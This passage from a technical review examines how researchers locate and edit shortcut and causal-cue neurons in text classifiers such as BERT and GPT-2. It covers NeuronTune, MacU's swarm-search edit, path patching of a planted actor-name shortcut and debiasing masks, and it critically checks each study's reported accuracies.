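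They compared this score with integrated gradients by zeroing the top neurons under each. With integrated gradients, zeroing 20 neurons raised accuracy on texts from other topics and sources by up to 6.9%, and accuracy jumped suddenly when some single neurons were zeroed. The activation score did not identify those neurons. Yet zeroing even 30% of feed-forward neurons, in the order the activation score ranked them, raised accuracy on other sources by about 6%. Activations evidently helped to find neurons the detector did not need, but not the few that hurt accuracy most.

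### NeuronTune: comparing right and wrong predictions

All these methods need someone to name the cue first. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, avoid this by using the classifier's own mistakes. They examine the vector that the classification head reads, and call each of its coordinates a dimension or neuron. For each dimension and each class, they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified examples − median activation on correctly classified examples,

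where all the examples belong to that class. A dimension with a positive δ is "biased". The reasoning is that if high activations go with errors, the dimension probably represents something irrelevant to the class. Zheng and colleagues set the biased dimensions to zero and retrain only the head, using equal numbers of examples from each class. They repeat both steps several times.

Here is an invented example with five correctly classified and five misclassified entailment pairs:

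| Dimension | Activations, correct | Activations, misclassified | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, **0.2**, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.6, **0.7**, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5 |
| B | 0.4, 0.7, **0.8**, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, **0.3**, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |

NeuronTune would zero A and keep B. Perhaps A responds to negation words, and most of the misclassified pairs contain one. But A could also carry genuine evidence of contradiction. If the classifier mistook these entailment pairs for contradictions, any neuron that raises the contradiction score was probably active on them, whether the error came from a shortcut, an unfamiliar construction or a wrong label in the data.

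Zheng and colleagues expect most dimensions to mix shortcut and causal cues. They don't claim that a biased dimension contains only shortcut cues, and they don't try to separate the two kinds. They argue that a dimension biased for one class can't be a main source of evidence for another, so they zero it for all classes. A neuron that detects real contradictions, as A above might, would be a counterexample.

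The default threshold of zero would also make the rule zero out most dimensions that carry no information. A dimension of pure noise has about an even chance of a positive δ in each class, so with three classes the chance of at least one positive value is about 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8.

### The linear model behind the rule

The theoretical case for δ rests on a linear model. In simplified form, each example has a causal component c and a shortcut component s, and the label y is either +μ or −μ:

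y = c + noise

s = y + noise with probability p, and −y + noise otherwise

activation of a neuron = Ac + Bs

For an example with label +μ, the activation is about Aμ + Bμ when the shortcut holds and Aμ − Bμ when it fails. Suppose the shortcut holds for most of the correctly classified examples and fails for most of the misclassified ones. Then

δ ≈ (Aμ − Bμ) − (Aμ + Bμ) = −2Bμ,

which is positive if B is negative, meaning that the neuron's activation rises when the shortcut fails.

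This only works if the shortcut is strong enough to cause most of the errors. Zheng and colleagues assume that p is above 3/4 and that the label follows the causal component much more noisily than the shortcut component follows the label. By their derivation, training then gives the shortcut a weight of about 2p − 1 and the causal component a weight of about 2 − 2p. When the shortcut fails on a positive example, the average output is

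(2 − 2p)μ − (2p − 1)μ = (3 − 4p)μ,

which has the wrong sign only if p is above 3/4. At p = 0.95 it is −0.8μ, a clear error, but at p = 0.7 it is +0.2μ and the classifier is usually still right.

The text data they use do not meet this condition. In their MNLI training set, predicting a contradiction when, and only when, a negation is present would be right for 70% of pairs. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, the shortcut cue is a mention of a demographic group. Predicting that a comment is toxic when, and only when, it contains such a mention would be right for 62% of the training comments.

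The derivation also covers only the label +μ. For −μ the sign reverses, so neurons with a positive B get a positive δ. Since NeuronTune combines the results for all classes, it would then zero every neuron that responds to the shortcut, including those that mostly carry causal evidence. In the experiments, Zheng and colleagues take the absolute value of each activation first, which changes the rule again. A neuron that responds only to the shortcut has an activation of about +Bμ when the shortcut holds and −Bμ when it fails. The absolute values are equal, so δ is about zero and NeuronTune may miss this neuron.

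Real activations aren't necessarily symmetric around zero like this. One synthetic test had one causal, one shortcut and one noise dimension. The shortcut dimension was close to either 0 or 1, and the rule did identify it. Zheng and colleagues then suppressed the noise dimension too.

The NeuronTune paper also proves that retraining brings the classifier closer to an unbiased one, but the proof assumes that A and B are about equal for every neuron. That would mean the original classifier gives the two components about equal weight, which contradicts the last step of the proof, where nearly all the weight must be on the shortcut. The case for NeuronTune therefore depends on its experiments.

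### Results on text

Zheng and colleagues judge the method by worst-group accuracy. They group the test examples by correct label and shortcut cue, for example entailment pairs with a negation, and report the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. About 76% of the MNLI training pairs with a negation are contradictions, so the other pairs with a negation are the ones at risk. These are the worst-group accuracies for BERT:

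| Procedure | MNLI (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Head retrained with balanced classes, no neurons zeroed | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| NeuronTune, neurons identified on training data | 42.0 | 80.0 |
| NeuronTune, neurons identified on validation data | 72.1 | 82.4 |

The standard version, in the last row, gains 4.2 points on MNLI and 25.0 on CivilComments, but its average accuracy falls from 82.4% to 81.1% on MNLI and from 92.6% to 89.2% on CivilComments.

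Retraining the head with balanced classes accounts for 24.1 of the 25.0 points gained on CivilComments, the larger gain, and zeroing the biased dimensions adds only 0.9. Only about 11% of the training comments are toxic, so the original classifier probably did badly on toxic comments because it had learned to predict "toxic" too rarely. On MNLI, where the three labels are almost equally common, retraining alone reduced performance on the worst group. Also zeroing the biased dimensions raised it by 8.7 points compared with retraining alone, which is the best evidence that the neuron selection is useful.

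Zheng and colleagues do not compare the selected dimensions with an equal number of random ones, so part of the benefit could come from giving the head fewer dimensions. The benefit is therefore not evidence that the selected dimensions carry negation. For photographs, they show which images activate the biased dimensions most strongly. In one case, the label was "not blond" and all the images were of women, which suggests that those dimensions encode gender. They show nothing similar for text.

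NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 30 points lower when it used the training data instead of the validation data to find the neurons, and the results had a standard deviation of 10.5 points between runs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the classifier has memorised patterns in its training data, so its mistakes there are not typical. NeuronTune needs no labels for the shortcut cue, but it needs examples with correct class labels that the classifier was not trained on. The MNLI validation set that Zheng and colleagues used has more than 82,000 pairs.

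NeuronTune also examines only the last layer, where Matton and de Oliveira found label information in many coordinates. Earlier neurons may already have spread the effect of a negation in the hypothesis across many of that layer's dimensions. Zeroing some of those dimensions limits the information available to the classification head, but it neither changes nor identifies the earlier neurons.

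## Where shortcut neurons and causal-cue neurons lie, and how far they overlap

Unlike the other researchers discussed so far, Sun and colleagues searched the same classifiers for both shortcut neurons and causal-cue neurons. They report that the two groups lie close together in the upper layers of BERT and share some neurons. Other researchers have found shortcuts at other depths. The overlap has several possible causes, some unrelated to the network.

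### MacU's maps of BERT

Sun and colleagues applied MacU to BERT-base classifiers for SST-2 and SNLI and plotted, by layer, the shortcut and causal-cue neurons it found. On both datasets, most neurons of each kind are in layers 8 to 12. Causal-cue neurons tend to be in deeper feed-forward layers, closer to the output, and shortcut neurons in shallower ones. They also plotted the neurons that belong to both groups.

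Sun and colleagues publish only these plots. They call the overlap significant but give no counts for it, for either group, or for any layer, so "shallower" could mean a difference of one layer or several. They also show only one map per dataset. The three copies of BERT that Ravuru and Srivastava trained differed noticeably in how much they relied on word overlap, so a small difference in depth might not recur in another copy.

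### Why Sae Lim and colleagues found a narrower band

Sae Lim and colleagues also studied BERT-base, but they measured the strongest effects for word overlap in the last two layers. Both results may be right, because the studies differ in the cue, the kind of neuron and the position in the text.

Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so the network can't represent it until attention has combined information from the premise and the hypothesis. The identity of a single word, however, is available from the first layer. Neurons for overlap should therefore lie deeper than neurons for the single words on MacU's lists. This can't be the whole explanation, since most of MacU's neurons are in the upper layers too.

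MacU's maps show only feed-forward neurons, but more than half of the values that Sae Lim and colleagues scored are probably coordinates of other vectors, such as a layer's output. Each coordinate of a layer's output receives contributions from all 3,072 feed-forward neurons, so replacing it can have a larger effect than replacing any one of those neurons. Sae Lim and colleagues do not break down their results by kind of neuron.

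Position is probably the most important difference. Sae Lim and colleagues replaced activations only at CLS, so their search can't detect a layer 3 neuron that responds to a word at that word's own position. It can detect the signal only after attention has carried it to CLS. Da and colleagues examined the CLS vector for the effects of gendered words on sentiment. They also found the strongest effects in the last three or four layers, although their cue was a single word.

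The measure may also favour late layers. A change to the CLS vector in layer 12 goes straight to the classification head, while later layers can dilute or undo a change in layer 2. When Sae Lim and colleagues ran a control with low-overlap pairs, the most sensitive neurons were again in the top layers, so some of the concentration near the output would probably appear for any cue.

MacU could have a similar bias. It measures a neuron's effect on attention scores, and if those scores come from a late layer, the neurons just below that layer have the most direct influence on them. Neither group tried the other's method on its own classifier. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurements.

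### A planted shortcut traced from name to label

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided much of the uncertainty about cues by planting a shortcut themselves. To build their dataset, ActorCorr, they cut IMDB reviews down to two sentences, detected the actors' names and replaced some of them. In the training data, the name of one arbitrarily chosen actor (the "Good" actor) appeared only in positive reviews, and the name of another (the "Bad" actor) appeared only in negative ones.

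They fine-tuned GPT-2 on this dataset. GPT-2 reads text from left to right, so they put the review in a prompt that ended with "LABEL:" and compared the model's scores for the two possible answers. The planted names occurred in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or 72 reviews. These are the average accuracies over four trained models when they inserted the names into test reviews:

| Correct label | With Good actor (%) | With original name (%) | With Bad actor (%) |
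|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. Accuracy on reviews with a misleading name still fell by 4 points when each name occurred in 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those had the expected label.

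Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find where the name takes effect. Path patching is activation patching in which the researcher also chooses which later parts of the network receive the replacement. They started with positive reviews containing the Bad actor's name and took replacement activations from the same reviews with a random name of the same gender and token count. They searched whole feed-forward layers and individual attention heads (the units that work in parallel within each attention layer), but not single neurons.

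1. **Direct effects on the label.** They first let each replacement act only on the final output. A few attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers had the largest effects, and one head in the last layer stood out. No feed-forward layer had a significant direct effect. They called these heads Label Heads.
2. **Effects through the Label Heads.** They then let each replacement act only through the information that the Label Heads read. Now the feed-forward layers mattered most, especially the first one, though many later ones contributed.

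Eshuijs and colleagues infer that the first feed-forward layer adds information associated with the actor's name at the name's position. The Label Heads, operating at the end of the prompt, then read this information and turn it into evidence for a label. The patching results support this route, but the idea that the first layer retrieves facts about the actor comes mostly from earlier studies of how language models recall facts.

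To test the route, they ran reviews containing a random name and replaced only the activations along the route with those from a run with the Bad actor's name. On positive reviews, changing the name itself lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%, and replacing only the activations lowered it to 72.1%. On negative reviews, changing the name raised accuracy from 72.2% to 88.8%, and replacing only the activations raised it to 83.6%. By their calculation, the route reproduces 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. The rest must take other routes, perhaps through the later feed-forward layers.

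Disabling the heads that contributed most to the label reduced the average accuracy drop from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the model did not need these heads to classify ordinary sentiment. With the heads disabled, the Bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the Good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points.

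When Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the search with other names and frequencies, the three most important heads changed, but all of them were in the last three layers. They also report that rarer shortcuts involve more components, and suggest that only common shortcuts have dedicated components. However, the model may have learned little of the shortcut at the lowest frequencies. For the actors in that comparison, the Good actor's name did not lower accuracy on negative reviews when it was in 0.03% or less of the training data. A search for the source of a negligible effect could easily pick out many components by chance.

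They also turned the result into a way to detect shortcut words, Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads with the strongest effect on the label and computes, for each token i,

score(i) = sum over these heads of [ attention to token i × label evidence the head would take from token i ].

They compared this with integrated gradients applied to the input words, and with LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The task was to tell the Bad actor's name from random names by their scores. Integrated gradients did this less well than either of the other methods. Neuron searches based on integrated gradients may have the same weakness, although scoring neurons is a different task from scoring words.

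In reviews without planted names, Head-based Token Attribution also gave high scores to real sentiment words such as "good", and to the "10" in "4/10". Late attention heads therefore seem to convert causal cues into labels much as they do shortcut cues. Eshuijs and colleagues do not say whether the same individual heads handle both kinds of cue.

Their results suggest that a shortcut can't always be assigned to a single layer. The planted shortcut has an early stage at the name and a late stage at the position where the model gives its answer. A search confined to the answer position, like Sae Lim and colleagues' search at CLS, would find only the late stage. BERT may work differently, however, because its attention runs in both directions and GPT-2's does not.

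### Do shortcuts act before or after real evidence?

MacU's ordering may reflect complexity, with simple shortcuts in shallow layers and context-dependent evidence in deeper ones. Hatua (2025) provides some support for this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*. Hatua replaced activations one layer at a time in a GPT-2 that had not been fine-tuned, and read off the sentiment with a linear probe. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its strongest effects in the first four layers, at the word's position. Simple negation and sarcasm had their strongest effects in the last layer.

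But in a second experiment, plain swaps such as "incredible" for "abysmal" also peaked in the last layer. A likely reason is that the first experiment replaced activations only at the sentiment word, while the second included positions that the word's influence reaches later. If so, Hatua's results show again how much the position matters. They also separate single words from context rather than shortcut cues from causal cues, since a single word such as "dreadful" can be a causal cue.

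Evidence from larger models points the other way. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six language models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The shortcut is to ignore "not" and favour a word associated with amphibians, such as "frog". The models ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts. Yet in at least 95% of cases, adding the negation shifted the models towards the right answer, so they did process it.

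Zhou and colleagues then restricted attention in the later layers so that the last token could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. The best layer at which to start the restriction was always in the second half of the network. In two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they traced the correct processing of "not" to attention in the middle layers. Here the shortcut acts after the real evidence, the reverse of MacU's ordering. The gains are probably a little overstated, because Zhou and colleagues chose each model's best starting layer on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. The result doesn't refute MacU's maps, because these models complete sentences and have no classification head, but it does rule out a general law that shortcuts come first.

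The main results for text, with layers counted from 1, are:

| Study | Model | Cue | Where the effects are strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | BERT-base, fine-tuned | Listed words | Layers 8 to 12 of 12, shortcut neurons shallower |
| Sae Lim and colleagues | BERT-base, fine-tuned | Word overlap | Layers 11 and 12 of 12, at CLS |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Planted actors' names | Layer 1 at the name, then heads in layers 11 and 12 |
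| Hatua | GPT-2, not fine-tuned | Sentiment words | Layers 1 to 4, at the word |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six larger language models | Associations that ignore "not" | Attention in the second half |

Research on image classifiers shows that the depth of a shortcut can change when only the cue changes. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided image networks into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on images with a shortcut and the others on clean images, then compared error rates on clean test images. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. Earlier blocks mostly encoded it, and the last block caused most of the loss of real features (67% to 88% in their main comparison).

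How early the shortcut was encoded varied widely, however. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding of a watermark in the corner of the image. In the same network, the fifth block alone accounted for 59% when the shortcut was a link between gender and hair colour. If text classifiers behave similarly, knowing where one kind of shortcut cue is encoded is little help in locating another.

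### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two groups of neurons can share members even if nothing connects them. If a network has N neurons and two searches pick n₁ and n₂ of them at random, the expected number in both groups is

expected overlap = n₁ · n₂ / N.

BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Two random groups of 1,000 would share about 27 neurons (1,000 × 1,000 / 36,864), and rarely more than about 37. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, because Sun and colleagues don't report the sizes of their groups. Larger groups would share a larger fraction of their neurons by chance. Two random groups of 5,000 would share about 678, nearly 14% of each group, and two random groups that each contained half of all neurons would share about half their members.

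The baseline also rises when both groups lie in the same layers. Layers 8 to 12 contain 15,360 feed-forward neurons, and two random groups of 1,000 drawn from them would share about 65. A fair comparison would therefore apply the formula to each layer separately and add the results. A plot that shows some shared neurons but gives no counts isn't enough to tell whether the overlap exceeds this baseline.

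Even an overlap well above chance could have a trivial cause. Some neurons affect attention on almost any text, so they would score highly with any word list. A control search with an unrelated list, such as the names of colours, would show how many of the shared neurons do this.

The factor missing from MacU's printed formula may add to the problem. If the omission is not just a misprint, a neuron with a tiny activation can score highly in both searches and appear to be an important shared neuron even though it has almost no effect.

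### Overlap that comes from the word lists

The word lists also create overlap. The causal words for one label are shortcut words for the others, so every causal word is on at least one shortcut list. "Beautiful", for example, is causal for positive and a shortcut for negative, and "fail" is the reverse.

Like a negation neuron, a neuron that only draws attention to "fail" can therefore score in both searches, but on reviews with different predicted labels. A neuron that draws attention to sentiment words would score in both even on a single review. Suppose the classifier predicts positive for a review that contains both "beautiful" and "fail", and the neuron raises the attention on "beautiful" from 0.10 to 0.15 and on "fail" from 0.08 to 0.12 (invented numbers). If both words are among the top tokens throughout, the attention part of the proximity rises by 0.05 for the causal list and by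 0.04 for the shortcut list. Such a neuron is useful to any sentiment classifier and has no particular connection with shortcuts.

How much overlap this creates depends on how often the words appear in texts with the opposite prediction. "Beautiful" probably occurs mostly in reviews that the classifier labels positive, so a neuron for that word alone should score much higher in the causal search. Sun and colleagues could measure the effect by repeating the shortcut search with only the irrelevant words, though any neurons still shared would need another explanation.

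The lists might also explain the difference in depth. The only words that are never causal are the irrelevant ones, such as "where", "a" and "is". If shortcut neurons do lie in shallower layers, that may be because the neurons that direct attention to common function words lie there. We could then infer little about where the neurons for cues such as "unflinchingly" or a director's name lie.

### Overlap that fine-tuning creates

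We also have good reason to expect some real overlap, because fine-tuning can make the network represent a neutral word much like a sentiment word. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed this with RoBERTa-base. The researchers filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned the model on them. Before and after training, they fed the model single words, averaged the vectors from its last layer, and looked for the words with the most similar vectors.

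| Word | Most similar words before | Most similar words after |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, online | baffled, flawed, disappointing |
| book | cook, store, feel | benefited, perfect, reassured |

Chew and colleagues measured the shift by taking the 100 nearest neighbours of a word before and after training and having a separate classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews, rate their sentiment. For "movie", the neighbours' ratings changed by an average of 67.4 percentage points when the model was trained on filtered data, but by only 0.09 points when it was trained on unfiltered data. For "film", which they had not tied to either label, the change was 0.03 points even with filtered data, so the shift was specific to the word with the planted correlation.

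The effect also appeared when the planted correlation held in 80% or 90% of cases, and it grew with the strength of the correlation. It also occurs in SST-2 without a planted correlation, where 92% of the texts that mention "Spielberg" are positive. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "Spielberg" were mostly similar-looking names such as "Rosenberg" and "Goldberg". Afterwards, they included "exquisite", "important" and "remarkable".

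If "Spielberg" and "exquisite" have similar vectors, neurons that receive those vectors will respond to both words. Such a neuron carries both a shortcut cue ("Spielberg") and a causal cue ("exquisite"), so zeroing it would weaken both.

Chew and colleagues also found evidence that these shifts in the word vectors affect predictions. The model trained on filtered reviews was 95.7% accurate on test reviews filtered in the same way, but 53.3% accurate on unfiltered reviews that contained "book" or "movie". When they penalised changes to the pre-trained weights during fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" changed much less and accuracy on those unfiltered reviews rose to 91.3%. The penalty may also have helped in other ways, so this does not prove that the shifts caused the errors.

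Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on photographs of skin lesions. The shortcut cue was a coloured patch, which appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron near the output, they measured what share of the image region it focused on lay within the patch. In a convolutional network, some neurons focused consistently on the patch and others on the lesion, but many switched between the two from image to image. They found no clear set of patch neurons in a vision transformer, perhaps partly because its neurons' focus was spread more widely over the image, which lowers this score whatever a neuron encodes.

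Le and colleagues also removed connections in the convolutional network that seemed to encode the patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. They conclude that the removed connections also carried information about malignancy. BERT is also a transformer, but it is only loosely comparable to image classifiers, and the comparison doesn't show how many of BERT's neurons carry both shortcut and causal cues.

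Chew and colleagues looked only at the last layer, and they did not examine individual neurons either. Matton and de Oliveira found that a fine-tuned classifier stores the label in many coordinates of that layer. Any word that the classifier has learned to associate with "positive" will therefore look similar to other positive words there, regardless of what happened in earlier layers. The first stage of the route that Eshuijs and colleagues traced suggests that the two cues could still have separate neurons earlier on. Comparing the neighbours of "Spielberg" after each layer would show where its vector begins to resemble that of "exquisite".

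## Editing the located neurons and retesting the classifier

Zeroing every shortcut neuron also weakens any causal cues that those neurons carry. One alternative is pruning, which removes neurons or weights selected through training or by a validation score. Another is retraining part of the classifier, such as the classification head in NeuronTune or the incoming weights of 700 neurons in the gradient unlearning of Sae Lim and colleagues. MacU instead searches for new values for the neurons that carry both shortcut and causal cues.

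After retraining, the located components may no longer be the important ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on several tasks, including SST-2, and repeatedly measured how strongly each connection between components affected the output. The important connections shifted a lot, even on a task where the model started with over 85% accuracy. Attention changed much more than the feed-forward layers did, so located feed-forward neurons probably stay important for longer than located attention components. NeuronTune partly avoids the problem by locating neurons again after each round of retraining.

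### MacU's edit

Sun and colleagues zero the neurons that only the shortcut search found. For the neurons that both searches found, they use particle swarm optimization, a general method that looks for good values by trial and error. Each "particle" is one candidate edit, a list with one value for every shared neuron. The score of a candidate x, called its fitness, is

fitness(x) = proximity to the causal list − proximity to the shortcut list,

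where proximity is the same measure of attention to listed words that MacU uses to locate neurons. After each round, every particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best position it has found itself (p), and partly towards the best position that any particle has found (g):

new velocity = w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

new position = x + new velocity

The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random. Sun and colleagues set w to 0.5 and both c₁ and c₂ to 1.5, keep the values between −1 and 1, and stop after 40 rounds. Here is one update for a particle with two neurons, using invented values and r₁ = 0.4, r₂ = 0.6:

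| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current position x | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Current velocity v | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Particle's own best p | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Best of all particles g | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| New velocity | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| New position | 0.93 | 0.31 |

For neuron 1, the new velocity is 0.5 × 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.53. The classifier then runs with the new values. If its proximity is 0.90 to the causal list and 0.55 to the shortcut list, the fitness is 0.35. This position becomes the particle's best if its previous best fitness was 0.30, but the shared best does not change if another particle has already reached 0.40.

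This search needs no gradients, so the sudden jumps in proximity that cause trouble for MacU's locating formula aren't a problem here. It also doesn't use the correct labels. It rewards attention to words on the causal list for whichever label the classifier predicts, so any gain in accuracy is a side effect.

As with the locating formula, it is unclear what the search changes. A single number can't specify all of a neuron's weights, so the number might be a constant that replaces the neuron's activation. If so, the neuron would no longer respond to any cue, and the edit would destroy its causal information just as zeroing does. The search could then do little more than shift the classifier's general preference for some labels over others.

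If the number multiplies the activation instead, the search can do something that zeroing can't. Scaling a single neuron weakens both of its cues in the same proportion, but two neurons can partly cancel each other. In this invented example, both neurons respond to both cues:

| Setting | Effect of shortcut cue on output | Effect of causal cue on output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
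| Neuron B alone | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Both unchanged | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Both zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| A unchanged, B multiplied by −1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last setting removes the shortcut and keeps two thirds of the causal effect. Cancellation would be less exact in a real network because its layers aren't linear. Sun and colleagues don't say which kind of number they mean, how many neurons they edited or how many particles they used.

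### Accuracy after the edit

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on 8,544 examples from SST-2 and 20,000 from SNLI, a small part of each dataset. They compared MacU with several methods that change the training. NFL is the penalty on changes to the pre-trained model that Chew and colleagues proposed. Product of experts (PoE) trains the classifier alongside a model that sees only the hypothesis, so the classifier gains little by learning what the hypothesis alone gives away. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

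| Test set (number of texts) | Fine-tuned | MacU | NFL | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | | | | |
| SST-2 (1,818) | 90.30 | 90.52 | 88.24 | – |
| IMDB (487) | 84.01 | 87.68 | 84.02 | – |
| Yelp (5,166) | 86.51 | 87.71 | 87.10 | – |
| Human-CAD (487) | 74.13 | 80.17 | 81.81 | – |
| Contrast (487) | 70.94 | 75.42 | 73.86 | – |
| Average | 81.17 | 84.30 | 83.01 | – |
| **Entailment** | | | | |
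| SNLI (4,801) | 84.37 | 84.76 | 83.21 | 83.40 |
| MNLI (9,909) | 61.85 | 65.27 | 62.33 | 64.10 |
| Human-CAD (1,000) | 56.35 | 59.43 | 58.62 | 66.20 |
| Diagnostic (1,104) | 49.18 | 52.26 | 51.26 | 50.36 |
| Stress (9,822) | 59.42 | 60.03 | 60.00 | 37.95 |
| Break (8,193) | 60.45 | 62.14 | 65.07 | 63.13 |
| Average | 61.93 | 63.98 | 63.41 | 60.86 |

Human-CAD is the data that crowd workers rewrote for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, and Contrast consists of contrast sets. Diagnostic, Stress and Break are challenge sets for entailment. Each hypothesis in Break is an SNLI premise with one word replaced.

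MacU has the best average on both tasks and improves on ordinary fine-tuning on every test set. The gains on the original datasets are tiny, at 0.22 points on SST-2 (four sentences) and 0.39 points on SNLI (about 19 pairs). The gain on the rewritten reviews is much larger in points, at 6.04, but amounts to about 29 reviews. The gain on MNLI, 3.42 points on nearly 10,000 pairs, is too large to be due to which pairs happened to be in the test set.

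The result could still depend on the particular copy of BERT. Sun and colleagues report no error bars and don't mention repeated runs with different random seeds. They may have averaged several runs, because one run on 1,000 pairs can't produce an accuracy of 59.43%, but readers still can't tell how much the results vary.

When Sun and colleagues applied MacU to the classifier trained with NFL, accuracy on MNLI rose from 62.33% to 71.07%, but accuracy on Stress fell from 60.00% to 48.07%. An edit that removed only shortcuts would be unlikely to lower accuracy on a challenge set by about 12 points.

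PoE beats MacU by 6.8 points on Human-CAD and by 1 point on Break, and NFL beats MacU by 2.9 points on Break. Sun and colleagues think PoE does well on these two sets because their labels are easier to predict from the hypothesis alone. When a fine-tuned BERT saw only the hypothesis, it got 76.49% of Break right but only 46.64% of Human-CAD, slightly above its 45.34% on SNLI. The explanation is therefore weaker for Human-CAD than for Break, although PoE's lead is larger on Human-CAD.

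They also tested the Human-CAD pairs that BERT got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis. With both sentences, fine-tuned BERT got 52.15% of these right, MacU 58.97% and PoE 69.54%. If these pairs make up the remaining 53.36% of the set, accuracy on the other pairs must have fallen from about 61% with BERT to 60% with MacU, and MacU's whole gain came from pairs with a misleading hypothesis. Removing a shortcut should produce this pattern, but part of it may be a selection effect. BERT's own errors define the subset, so many other changes to the model would also raise accuracy on it.

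Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments with three larger models, Qwen-2-1.5B, LLaMA-2-7B and GLM-4-9B. MacU raised their average accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points on sentiment and 1.0 to 1.3 points on entailment. (The published entailment average for Qwen is 79.56%, but its six accuracies average 79.40%.) These models made fewer errors than BERT to begin with, but MacU removed a similar share of them, 11% to 20% on sentiment and 5% to 7% on entailment, compared with 17% and 5% for BERT.

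### Weak points in the comparisons

To justify the swarm search, Sun and colleagues compared it with zeroing every located shortcut neuron. Zeroing lowered accuracy from 84.37% to 83.20% on SNLI and from 90.30% to 89.46% on SST-2, while the full MacU edit raised it slightly on both. They conclude that zeroing also destroys causal information.

That is plausible, but as with Sae Lim and colleagues' zeroing, the loss could also come from removing a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. Testing the zeroed classifier on the challenge sets would help separate the two explanations, but Sun and colleagues don't report those results. It would also be useful to compare against zeroing the shortcut-only neurons and leaving the shared ones alone. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the swarm search contributes.

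To compare locating methods, they located neurons a second time, using the classifier's performance on Human-CAD data instead of proximity. With these neurons edited, the classifier scored 83.16% on SNLI and 88.63% on SST-2, below both MacU and the unedited classifier. Here too, they report accuracy only on the original datasets, which is little evidence of which method is better at finding shortcut neurons.

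They also report a measure of how much each classifier still relies on shortcuts. This is the average proximity to the shortcut list, where lower is better:

| Method | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| NFL | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| PoE | 1.01 | – |
| MacU | 0.84 | 0.87 |

MacU has the lowest proximity values of all the methods tested. But the swarm search subtracts proximity in its fitness function, so it directly optimized this measure, while the other methods did not. Proximity is also a poor guide to accuracy on new data. NFL has by far the highest value on SNLI but the second-best average accuracy on entailment.

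### Learning which weights to prune

Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, had earlier edited a fine-tuned BERT without first locating any neurons. They froze the classifier's weights and trained a score for each one. The resulting mask sets weights with scores below a threshold to zero. It takes little storage, and a user can switch it off to get the original classifier back.

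The training has to favour masks that remove shortcuts. Meissner and colleagues therefore reduced the influence of examples that a weak model finds easy. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability b, and the masked classifier gives it a probability p, the loss for that example is

loss = −(1 − b) · log p.

An example with b = 0.95 has a weight of only 0.05, while one with b = 0.20 has a weight of 0.80. One of their weak models was a BERT trained on just 2,000 MNLI examples, on the assumption that so few examples teach it little beyond shortcuts. Another saw only the hypotheses, and for that one they used a product of experts instead of this loss. The results are averages over five seeds:

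| Procedure | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Entailment pairs with a negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 84.38 | 61.97 | 78.47 |
| Mask learned with the ordinary loss | 83.15 | 64.16 | 77.87 |
| Full retraining, weak model with 2,000 examples | 81.02 | 67.06 | 74.82 |
| Mask, weak model with 2,000 examples | 81.85 | 68.69 | 75.58 |
| Mask, hypothesis-only weak model | 82.87 | 64.26 | 79.03 |

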